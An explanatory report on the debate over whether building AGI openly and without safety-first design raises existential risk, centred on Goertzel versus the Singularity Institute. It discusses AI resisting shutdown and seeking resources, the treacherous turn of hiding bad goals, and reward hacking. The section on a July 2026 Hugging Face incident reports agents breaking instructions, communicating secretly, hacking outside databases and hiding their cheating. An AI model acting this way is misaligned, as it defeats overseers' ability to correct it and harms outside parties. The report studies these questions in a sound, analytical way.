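# Does open development of AGI without safety-first design increase existential risk?

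## The claim, its terms and where the dispute began

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Researchers have argued since at least 2000 about whether anyone should build AGI before knowing how to make it safe, and nearly as long about whether to build it in public. People often treat two claims in this dispute as one. The design claim is that building AGI without a safety-first design raises existential risk. The openness claim is that developing such an AGI openly raises it further.

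Someone can accept the claim about design without the claim about openness, or the reverse. A person who thinks an unsafe AGI would be as deadly in a locked laboratory as on a public server may see little added risk in openness. Another person may reject the design claim but still worry about openness, because they think ordinary safeguards are enough as long as the developer keeps the system on its own machines, where the safeguards stay in place.

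### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify, but a war that killed a billion people would not if civilisation recovered. AI could cause an existential catastrophe through loss of control, where developers cannot stop a system from pursuing goals they did not intend, or through misuse, where people use a system to do the harm.

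In safety-first design, developers first choose an architecture that is safe because of how it is built, and then pursue capability. With added safeguards, developers build a system for capability, then train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its users. Today's large language models rely on added safeguards.

"Open" covers at least three practices, which differ in what they let an outsider do.

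| What the developer publishes | Understand it | Rebuild it | Run it | Modify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open science: papers on methods and results | Yes, as far as the papers go | Only with one's own code, data and computing power | No | No |
| Open source, in the full sense: code, training data and recipe | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power | Yes, after training it or if the developer adds the weights | Yes |
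| Open weights: the trained parameters | Partly, by probing and testing | No | Yes | Yes |

The source code of a hand-written program is more or less the whole system, but a language model also needs its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted and that hold what the model has learned. The code alone is of little use to someone who cannot afford the training. With the weights, a user can run the model on private hardware and fine-tune it, which means training it further to add abilities or remove safeguards. Usage of the term "open source" varies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, an explainer from 2026, uses it for any model with public source code, whether or not the training data is public too.

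### OpenCog and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was at the centre of the early dispute. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and Open Philanthropy later became one of its funders. The institute used the term "Friendly AI" for AI whose goals are reliably good for humans and stay so as the AI improves itself.

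Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was already running a company that aimed to build AGI, took the other side. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a 2025 reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he recalls that Yudkowsky visited the company, Webmind, in New York in 2000. Yudkowsky wanted the staff to stop working on AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. He also showed Goertzel a programming language he was developing to create AGI himself.

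Eight years later the institute was paying for Goertzel's work on OpenCog, an open-source platform for building AGI. The institute and Goertzel's next company, Novamente, were its founding sponsors. According to OpenCog's wiki page *The Open Cognition Project*, the institute funded one full-time engineer and one part-time developer from January 2008, while Novamente mainly contributed staff. According to a university profile of Goertzel, UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, Novamente also supplied the starting code but kept its own AI engine proprietary. OpenCog had a shared memory for knowledge, a scheduler, and slots into which researchers could plug different reasoning and learning algorithms. It also had a specific AGI design built on top of these components. Its stated long-term goal was to speed up the arrival of "beneficial AGI", and that goal included tools and protocols for safety.

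The Singularity Institute, which sponsored OpenCog, discussed the project's safety in the newsletter that announced it, the *February 2008 Update* (2008). The institute wrote that the early software would fall far short of AGI, so the deeper ethical problems would arise only later. It cited the view of Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, that a broad community of developers can provide oversight that a small, insular team cannot. But it also noted "obvious risks associated with the open source approach" as the system grew more intelligent. The institute thus raised a version of the openness claim in 2008 but left it unsettled.

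The same newsletter names Goertzel as the institute's Director of Research, but the title overstated the job. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, wrote that he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. After Tyler Emerson handed the leadership of the institute to Michael Vassar, the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus. Goertzel eventually gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. In 2010 he described these changes as normal for a small start-up. In 2025 he wrote that his time there ended in friendly disagreement "on many fundamentals", and he placed it in the "early aughts", which does not fit the newsletter. Both accounts are his own, but the 2010 one is probably more reliable because he wrote it closer to the events.

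On 10 October 2010 Goertzel published an appeal for money to build an "AGI toddler", a virtual or robotic agent that people could teach and study before going further. He estimated that 33 people could build it in about five years for $25 million, and that his colleagues had already implemented perhaps 40% of the design. A post about his project, apparently this one, drew many hostile comments. By his account, people influenced by the institute told him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone, and that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this commenter probably had no direct link to the institute, and in 2012 he said that none of the nasty comments came from its principals.

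### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's answer, on 29 October 2010, gave the dispute its best-known label, the "Scary Idea". He defined this as the institute's view that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something close to it, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". Earlier in the essay he described the view more bluntly, as the claim that human extinction would very likely result if he or anyone else actively trying to build advanced AGI succeeded. That version omits the exception for a provably safe design.

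Goertzel, a critic of the claim, acknowledged that this wording was his own. He wrote that he had tried to be fair "if approximative", because different people had put the idea in many different ways. He also said he could find no clear argument for it anywhere and had to assemble one himself, from premises about how rare human-friendly minds are, how fragile human values are and how suddenly AI might outgrow human control.

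Readers at the time disagreed about whether Goertzel had described the institute's position fairly. In a LessWrong discussion of his essay, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), one commenter found his reconstruction "completely congruent" with what the community had been writing, while another asked whether the idea was an official position at all. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed that it had never written up a clear formal argument for its major positions. He pointed instead to a newer paper of his, which claims that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes vastly superhuman, "could destroy everything we value". Goertzel did not dispute that claim. "Could" is much weaker than "highly likely", and weaker still than "almost certain to kill all humans", which is how Goertzel restated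 the Scary Idea in the same exchange.

Yudkowsky's own statements do support the design claim, though he gives no number. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. He said the developers would need to have worked with the right level of concern "from the ground up".

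The design claim therefore has a weak form (leaving out safety-first design raises the risk) and a strong form (leaving it out very probably ends humanity). Goertzel's essay disputes the strong form. He granted that AGI was a potential existential risk, but said he worried much more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for mass destruction than about one suddenly escaping control.

His definition does not include openness. OpenCog happened to be open source, but anyone who accepted the Scary Idea would have had the same objection to a secret OpenCog.

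### Four cases, and three things to compare them with

Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | Safety-first design | No safety-first design |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | A private project that works on safety from the ground up, as Yudkowsky hoped for | Closed language models with added safeguards, such as Anthropic's Claude |
| **Open** | A published architecture whose safety follows from its construction | OpenCog, as its critics saw it; open-weight language models with added safeguards |

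Comparing the two columns tests the design claim, and comparing open with closed development within the right-hand column tests the openness claim. Openness might well have a different effect in the left-hand column. If somebody found a design that really was safe, publishing it would let every other developer use it, but it would also let a careless one remove the safeguards.

The columns simplify the real choices. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argue that no method is likely to guarantee a friendly AGI, but that developers have options besides throttling the research or plunging in recklessly. They look for ways to make a friendly outcome more likely. They would presumably place their project somewhere between the columns, though someone who demands proof of friendliness would place it in the right-hand one.

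"Increases risk" also needs a second term: risk compared with what?

One possible baseline is a world without AGI, though that world would still face risks from engineered viruses and nuclear weapons. Goertzel suspects that people without AGI may be unable to cope with the technologies they are already building. He also does not believe that humanity will voluntarily halt technological progress. If he is right about that, a world without AGI is not an option, even if it would be safer.

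Comparing open AGI with closed AGI isolates the effect of openness, but the answer depends on who controls the closed system and how careful they are. In 2025, Goertzel feared that alarm about AGI would drive the work underground, where the least scrupulous people would do it, or give control to a small elite. For a single release, the same comparison gives the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

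The remaining comparison is with AGI that arrives later. Delay helps if researchers use the time to make AGI safer, but Goertzel objected that people die every day of diseases that AGI might cure. Those deaths matter in deciding whether a delay is worthwhile, but they are not existential risk, so they fall outside this report's question.

Whether open development of AGI increases existential risk depends on the baseline. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose humanity faces a 15% chance of existential catastrophe this century with no AGI, 10% if a careful closed developer builds it soon, 12% if an open project builds it soon, and 8% if the open project waits twenty years. Building openly and soon then raises the risk by two percentage points compared with closed development and by four compared with waiting, but lowers it by three compared with never building AGI. Two people could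 agree on all these figures and still disagree about the claim if they used different baselines.

### Who builds in the open now

Goertzel's current AGI project is Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, which his teams at SingularityNET and TrueAGI are developing. He describes it as very different from large language models, which he thinks lack the cognitive architecture needed for human-level intelligence. He says the team is designing Hyperon for self-understanding, deep reflection and moral agency, and that this makes good outcomes more likely but does not guarantee them. He also wants many people to contribute to AGI and govern it through decentralised platforms, which he calls "technically safer" than central control. These are a developer's statements about his own aims, and they do not establish that Hyperon has the properties he wants or is close to AGI.

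The other open developers are much larger, and they make language models. CBS News lists OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Moonshot, maker of Kimi K3, among the companies with open-weight models. OpenAI's leading models are now closed. On an older page of his website, written when OpenAI was new, Goertzel recommended it as a well-funded project that was starting with open-source development, but warned that it had not committed to staying open.

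In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he doubted the argument that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

Almost all the measurable evidence about open AI in 2026 comes from these language models, and its relevance to open AGI depends on where one expects AGI to come from. Goertzel is sure that scaling up language models will not produce it. In his view, the fact that users can easily strip the safeguards from an open-weight model is weak evidence about Hyperon. Someone who expects AGI to grow out of language models has to take that evidence much more seriously.

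## Why AGI without a safety-first design might cause catastrophe by default

People who expect catastrophe by default think an AGI would probably end humanity's future if its builders had not first worked out how to give it the right goals, even if nobody wanted that outcome or misused the system. Goertzel rejects this conclusion, but his 2010 essay on the Scary Idea listed four premises he thought it rested on. The first is that most possible minds are indifferent to people. The second is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift away from them. The third is that a hard takeoff, meaning a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI too fast for people to correct mistakes, is fairly likely. The fourth is that a hard takeoff from an AGI without a provably friendly design will probably produce a system that does not respect people's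 right to exist.

The last premise comes close to assuming the conclusion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) supports that premise by arguing that people need scarce resources to survive and that an AI may have other uses for those resources.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its conclusion in its title. A reader commenting on Goertzel's reply pointed out that the book's claim is about a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current technologies". The reader took this to mean neural networks, which developers grow by training rather than craft by hand. On that reading, the book leaves room for a safe AGI of some other kind, although Goertzel accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible.

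### Most possible minds do not care about people

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the Read the Sequences site, Yudkowsky imagines a map of every possible mind. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much from one another. The dot is surrounded by minds that are smarter than people but still recognisably persons, then by everything those minds might grow into, and then by a much larger region of minds that have little in common with any of them. He writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the same idea by comparing the political thinker Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. He argues that they seem like opposites only because we judge by the human range, and that their brains would look nearly identical side by side.

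Yudkowsky warns against generalising about possible minds in either direction. A trillion bits can specify 2 to the trillionth power different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has some property has that many chances to be true. An indifferent superintelligence is therefore almost certainly possible, but how likely developers are to build one does not follow from the number of possible indifferent minds. Similarly, almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, but most printed pages are readable because writers do not pick letters at random.

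Goertzel has made this objection since at least 2010, when Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a guest lecture to a class he co-taught at Rutgers University. As he recalled in his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, she told the students, in his paraphrase, that a superhuman AGI not carefully based on an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would have effectively no chance of being friendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, and then raise it among people. Salamon then fell back, he said, on the point that the risk was not zero and the stakes were high. The dialogue gives only Goertzel's account of this exchange, and Muehlhauser sympathised on the condition that Goertzel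 was remembering it correctly.

In 2025 Goertzel called future AGIs our "mind children". He expects them to come from a very biased distribution of minds that start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

I think he is right about random minds, but a process can be far from random and still miss its target.

Developers choose a neural network's training data and reward, and training then finds billions of numbers that score well. A network can score well for reasons its developers did not intend. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the task as reaching into the space of possible minds and selecting an AI that "prefers to be Friendly". The difficulty depends on how precisely developers can control which mind they get and on how small a share of possible minds is Friendly.

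### A near miss on human values can be disastrous

Yudkowsky and colleagues hold that what people ultimately value is extremely complicated, and that nobody can see this complexity by introspection. Yudkowsky also argues that value is fragile, so that leaving out one part can ruin the whole. In his example, an AI with every human value except the desire for novelty might find the best experience available and then repeat it forever.

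Goertzel (2015) quotes some cruder examples in a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Told to make people smile, a superintelligence might paralyse their faces into constant smiles. If its designers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Told to make people happy, it might implant electrodes in their pleasure centres. Each instruction specifies something people want but leaves out what normally comes with it.

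In 2010 Goertzel doubted that human value was particularly fragile, because it has changed over the centuries and already takes many forms. He expected it to keep evolving alongside AGI. In 2015 he added that Bostrom's examples mainly count against AIs that maximise an explicitly stated goal or reward. A different sort of AI might learn human values by interacting with people, without anyone having to write them down, though he granted that it could still learn the wrong lessons.

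Every change in human values has taken place among people with the same kind of brain, so this history tells us little about whether those values would survive a transfer into a very different kind of mind. Yudkowsky and colleagues don't want to freeze human values. They point out that an AI programmed with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But they worry that most random changes make values worse.

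The two sides' methods for giving an AI human values are more alike than their language suggests. Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed that an AI might learn these values by observing people, asking them questions and scanning their brains. Goertzel wants it to learn them through interaction. The two sides disagree about how sure people need to be that an AI has learned the values correctly before it becomes powerful.

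### Most goals give an AI reasons to gain resources and resist correction

Omohundro (2008) argues that, unless its designers take special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this without malice or a built-in wish to live, because it can't win games while switched off and more computers would let it examine more moves.

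Bostrom developed this into two theses, which Muehlhauser and Goertzel debated in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and keeping one's goals intact, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

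Yudkowsky and colleagues write that a superintelligent AI could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If it found a use for that energy that furthered its goals better than supporting human life, people would be unlikely to survive. They add that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, since people who recognised the danger would destroy it.

Goertzel accepts that resources would help many agents, but he denies that agents will therefore seek them. He thinks that inference assumes something like natural selection. He also objects that Bostrom's "wide range" of goals could mean 1% of goals or 90%, and that nobody knows enough to say which. In 2015 he argued that competition might even favour AIs that don't care about preserving their identity and goals, because an AI that insists on successors that share them has fewer designs to choose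 from and may lose. He compares humans who project survival and power-seeking onto superintelligence to a dog that expects every future super-dog to live for sex, meat and running around in fields.

Muehlhauser replied that intelligent systems make plans rather than just follow fixed rules. A planner can work out that resources would help it, whether or not evolution made it want them. If developers added rules against acquiring resources, a superhuman AGI would see that it could do better by getting around those rules. This answers the point about natural selection well, but only for an AI that plans towards a stable final goal. Goertzel doubts that a real superintelligence would work this way. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he expects real minds to run partly on other processes and their goals to drift.

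Even an indifferent superintelligence might not kill everyone. Goertzel suggests that it could find somewhere else to operate, beyond human detection, and leave people alone. A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal describes a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation tried to rule out routes to human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of people. It could not rule out an AI that secretly made extremely potent greenhouse gases in massive quantities. The essayists, who have long criticised environmental alarm and claim no expertise in AI, find this odd, since an AI able to commandeer that much industry could presumably make more warheads too. They mean this as a criticism of extinction scenarios, but it also weakens RAND's conclusion about nuclear war, which depends on the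 number of warheads that exist now.

### Whether intelligence brings better values

Goertzel's belief that an AGI's goals will drift weakens his own case for optimism. In 2015 he broke Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument into six steps and tended to agree with the first four. The fourth is that an AGI that has human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably stop pursuing those goals. He partly accepted the fifth, that it will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values. He mostly rejected the sixth, that this would quite likely end the human race. If he is right about the fourth step, a careful upbringing protects people less than he suggests, because the AGI may not keep what it learned, and his optimism depends on which goals it ends up with.

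Ben Goertzel thinks intelligence leads away from stupid goals. He answered Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that intelligence and final goals are highly interdependent in the actual world. In 2015 he wrote that a superintelligence that wants to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse may be possible in principle. He compared this to your head reassembling itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, which thermodynamics allows but nobody spends much time worrying about.

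Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that values nothing except calculating the decimals of pi, and Goertzel thought such a mind would probably end up with some less idiotic goal. One commenter on the dialogue countered that humans happily devote themselves to pi, proving theorems about it, building supercomputers to calculate it and writing books on it. Another commenter, under the LessWrong copy of the dialogue, put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that we can infer something about a system's goals from its great intelligence.

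By 2025 Goertzel was citing evidence for interdependence from animals and language models. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and tend to show more compassion, and humans tend to have broader compassion than most other mammals. But mammals also nurse their young and many live in groups, which might explain their compassion without any general law about intelligence. Humans, the most intelligent species, have also driven many others extinct. Goertzel also notes that developers can meaningfully influence language models' behaviour through training. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to teach an AI good values, but it is poor evidence for interdependence, because if training can push the same network towards different values, its intelligence does not determine them.

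The question of whether intelligence brings good values is much older than AI. According to a LessWrong summary of David Chalmers' paper *The Singularity*, if Hume was right that values are independent of intelligence, developers have to put good values into a machine themselves. If Kant was right, they will have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but the more rational it is, the better its values will be. Goertzel's confidence on this question has varied. In 2010 he thought intelligence might bring a sense of connectedness that discourages "squashing other sentiences", but he was not very certain either way.

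### A hard takeoff leaves no time for repair

If AI improved slowly, people could discover that its values were wrong and fix them. Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing effects on the speed of improvement. Better AI is better at AI research, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones may be harder. They expected the first effect to be stronger. By the time somebody writes the software for powerful AI, there may also be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies. They also thought human intelligence would be easy to surpass, since humans are the first species capable of building a technological civilisation and possibly the least intelligent one that could.

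Yudkowsky gave a simple version of the argument in a 1996 essay, which he has since partly repudiated and which Goertzel quotes in his 2015 review. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and AIs do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, when the speed would in theory become infinite.

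This assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. If each one needs *r* times as much work as the one before, it takes *r*/2 times as long, so the doublings speed up only if *r* is less than 2.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same (*r* = 1) | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months ... | Runs away within 4 years |
| 1.5 times | 2 years, 18 months, about 13 months ... | Runs away within 8 years |
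| Twice | 2 years, 2 years, 2 years ... | Steady growth |
| Three times | 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years ... | Slows down |

Physical limits would stop any real runaway, but the table shows why evidence that AI helps with AI research is not enough to support a hard takeoff. Measuring how much of the research AI performs is not enough either. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only five times as fast. The evidence would have to show that improvements of equal size were taking less and less time, and that this was likely to continue past the human level.

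In 2010 Goertzel considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely until some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected the path to that point to be somewhat gradual, which would give people a warning. But in 2015 he sided with Bostrom in expecting the gap between human-level AI and a technological Singularity, a transformation of the world by superhuman intelligence, to be much shorter than the sixteen years the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted. Kurzweil had put human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

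A takeoff over several years is still very different from Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which lasts minutes, hours or days and is over before most people notice anything. Bostrom writes that in such a case "the game is already lost". Goertzel fairly objects that this assumes a bad AGI from the start, when a fast takeoff could also begin from a friendly one. Speed still matters, though, because it removes the chance to correct an AGI that turns out not to be friendly. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell told Jaan Tallinn in a published conversation (GiveWell, 2011) that the Singularity Institute's work would be relevant only if a hard takeoff played out as the institute envisioned.

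Gradual progress helps only if people can see what is going wrong, and an AI might hide it. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel agrees that nobody can rule this out, but sees no reason to think it especially likely, and proposes studying it in AIs below human level. Such experiments could show whether weak systems deceive people and under what conditions. They could not fully settle whether a stronger AI would turn on people, because the kind Bostrom describes behaves well until it is strong.

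### Multiplying the premises

The conclusion needs several things to go wrong together. The premises can be combined into three probabilities: that an AGI without a safety-first design ends up with goals badly at odds with human values; that, given such goals, it becomes too powerful for people to correct; and that, given both, it ends humanity's future. The probability of catastrophe by this route is the product of the three. The figures below are invented, and neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel has endorsed them.

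| | Goals at odds with ours | Beyond correction | Ends humanity's future | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who accepts the premises | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | About 65% |
| Someone who doubts each of them | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5% |

The results differ by a factor of 43, although the sceptic has not dismissed any premise. With these numbers, the argument about goals matters most. If the believer adopts only the sceptic's figure for goals, the product falls from 65% to about 8%. Changing only the figure for correction gives about 22%, and changing only the last figure gives 36%.

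The later probabilities have to be conditional on the earlier ones. An AI with bad goals has a reason to hide them, so it is more likely to escape correction than an average AI. Multiplying by the chance that AGIs in general escape correction therefore gives an answer that is too low.

Even the lower result, 1.5%, is too high to ignore, since it means about one chance in 67 that humanity ends. But only the higher result supports the strong form of the design claim, that leaving out safety-first design very probably ends humanity. The weak form, that leaving it out raises the risk, depends on comparing the risk with and without the design. If a safety-first design cut the sceptic's first figure from 0.1 to 0.02, the product would fall from 1.5% to 0.3%. The sceptic could then accept that leaving out the design raises the risk fivefold and still reject the Scary Idea.

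Goertzel has always objected mainly to the step from "possible" to "likely". In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), which Muehlhauser offered him in reply, Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow, but wrote only that disaster "could" happen. Muehlhauser nevertheless confirmed in the dialogue that the much stronger Scary Idea was commonly held at the institute, so people there believed more than had been argued for in print.

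Goertzel admitted to a similar gap in his own argument. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and be benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could only argue rationally that this was plausible. He also observed that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This may be true of politics, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the project is.

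### What the Hugging Face incident adds

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. According to an essay in Breakthrough Journal, the agents violated their instructions, communicated secretly through message boards, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating.

The essayists give a mundane explanation for what the agents did. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the standard safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The agents had impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment. During training, undetected cheating had earned rewards, which reinforced both the cheating and the cover-up. The essayists see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially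 released models with reasonable safeguards.

Their explanation is plausible, but it does not remove the worry, since Omohundro's chess robot has no volition in any deep sense either. If the essayists are right about the training, the incident is a small example of the problem with Goertzel's reply about mind children. OpenAI trained its agents on a vast amount of human writing, rather than drawing them at random from the space of possible minds, and rewarded them for success. They still learned to cheat and hide it.

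The incident also resembles part of what Omohundro predicted, since the agents broke into other machines to pursue a narrow goal. It is much weaker evidence that AIs will seek resources in general or resist being turned off. Impossible tasks and missing safeguards made the behaviour more likely, and habitually covering up cheating falls far short of planning to wait until one can defeat humanity.

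The essayists compare such tests to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to learn how it fails. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but this test damaged the security of an outside company. The essayists also call the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to an AI that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website. But the first is misuse and the second is a minor loss of control, and a developer can try to prevent both without believing that humanity has a single will.

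The secrecy could keep people from noticing a failure in time. Some of the cheating had gone undetected in training, and the agents also covered up their cheating in the test. If people discovered such behaviour late, they could still have time to correct it in a takeoff that lasted years, but probably not in one that lasted days.

The incident shows that a model can have tendencies its developers did not want, which added safeguards then have to restrain. It does not show how well OpenAI's usual safeguards work, because OpenAI had turned them off. A superintelligence might also find ways around safeguards that no current system could find. Goertzel does not expect AGI to grow out of language models, but for someone who does, the incident is a reason to raise the first figure in the calculation above the sceptic's 0.1. It is much weaker evidence about the other two figures, which concern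 an AI far more powerful than these agents.

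## What a safety-first design would be, and whether one exists

A safety-first design would have to make bad goals unlikely, or keep an AGI with bad goals from doing much harm, before anyone made it powerful. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, found the same problems recurring in the research agendas of several institutes. They include value specification (getting an AGI to work towards the right goals), reliability (making it keep those goals, even when it modifies itself) and corrigibility (making it cooperate with people who try to fix a mistake in its design). Most proposed designs deal with only some of these problems.

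### Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. Yudkowsky assumed that the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so he cared more about designing an architecture that could recover from flawed rules than about writing perfect ones. Alex_Altair's wiki summary, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, sets out the main parts.

Friendliness, meaning benevolence towards sentient beings, is the AI's only top-level goal. The AI values other things, including its own improvement, only as far as it expects them to serve Friendliness. It therefore has a reason to keep this goal unchanged when it rewrites itself, because a less friendly successor would do less friendly things.

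The same reasoning would lead the AI to protect a mistaken goal. If the programmers define Friendliness wrongly and the AI takes their definition as correct, any later correction conflicts with the goal it already has. To prevent this, Yudkowsky proposed external reference semantics, in which the AI treats its current goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, held with some probability, and treats what the programmers tell it as evidence.

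For example, suppose the AI is 90% confident that a plan is friendly, and believes that its programmers object to 5% of friendly plans and 80% of unfriendly ones. If they object to this plan, its confidence falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.08), or 36%, and it has a reason to stop. But if it believes that they object to half of friendly plans and half of unfriendly ones, its confidence stays at 90% and it may go ahead. The correction works only while the AI trusts the programmers' judgement, and a superintelligence might have good reason to think that it understands Friendliness better than they do.

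Yudkowsky also proposed ways to correct deeper errors. The AI would learn the reasons behind the programmers' moral judgements, such as a belief in moral equality, so that it could work out how they would judge a new case and notice their mistakes. It should also be able to recognise an error in the goal architecture itself. If a hard takeoff became possible, the AI would delay it at the programmers' request while they caught up, which Yudkowsky called a "controlled ascent".

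If all this worked, the AI would stay benevolent through its own self-improvement and its makers' errors. But the design would be hard to turn into a working machine. Somebody would have to express "evidence about Friendliness" in mathematics, then check that a learning system had this goal and not another that produced the same answers during testing. Yudkowsky also expected faster computers to favour careless programmers, because brute force can make up for a lack of understanding in building an AI but not in making it Friendly.

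### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) as a goal for such a system. The AI would work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and act on that where their wishes agreed. Goertzel and Pitt quote his description, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and "had grown up farther together". In their example, Bob Jones often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would exclude that desire because the person Bob wants to be does not have it.

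Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) addresses only which values an AI should pursue, so it would still need an AI that pursues them reliably. Its appeal is that it would not lock in the values people hold today.

Goertzel and Pitt object that programmers could implement the extrapolation in many ways, and that choosing between them would take subtle human judgement. They see no strong reason to expect that everyone's extrapolated wishes would agree, or that people would recognise the result as something they wanted. Goertzel had already proposed an alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, which looks for a compact and consistent set of values close to those humanity already holds. It would also rule out killing Martians, but only because few people want to kill them. If hatred of Martians were common, the method would presumably preserve it. Yudkowsky designed CEV to remove errors of this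 sort.

Goertzel and Pitt later preferred a "blended" volition, in which people with opposed views would explore possible futures together in detail until they all agreed that the result kept enough of the essence of their own view. Facilitators used a similar method in South Africa to help end apartheid peacefully. People do the extrapolating instead of a program, so the work could start with existing technology. But getting everyone on Earth to agree is much harder than getting the parties in one country to agree.

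### Goertzel's case that proof is infeasible

In his 2010 essay on the Scary Idea, Goertzel complained that proponents of "provably" safe AGI rarely explained what they meant by "provably". His best guess was that they meant an AGI whose safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He doubted that anyone could build even that.

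A proof is about a mathematical object, so applying it to a physical computer requires assuming certain laws of physics, and a later revision of physics might make the proof irrelevant. The assumptions also can't cover everything that might happen. Goertzel's deliberately outlandish example is an alien race that waits for us to reach an IQ of 333 and then eats us.

Goertzel also thinks safety is too vague to define formally. Someone might prove that an AGI would always achieve a goal *G*, but nobody knows how to write "safe" or "friendly" as a precise *G*. He thinks people grasp human values mostly through habit, empathy and remembered experience, and that an AGI would learn them best by interacting with people, which makes guarantees difficult.

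Goertzel strongly suspects that any system with high general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power will be unpredictable to some degree. He bases this on neuroscience and on his own design work.

He allowed one possible exception, his own design GOLEM, as a possible path to an AGI that provably never strays far from its initial goal. He thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public. But he considered it impractical because it would waste so much computation, so GOLEM supports his case against proof. Even with unlimited computing power, keeping an initial goal would not ensure that the goal was good.

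### Guaranteed Safe AI

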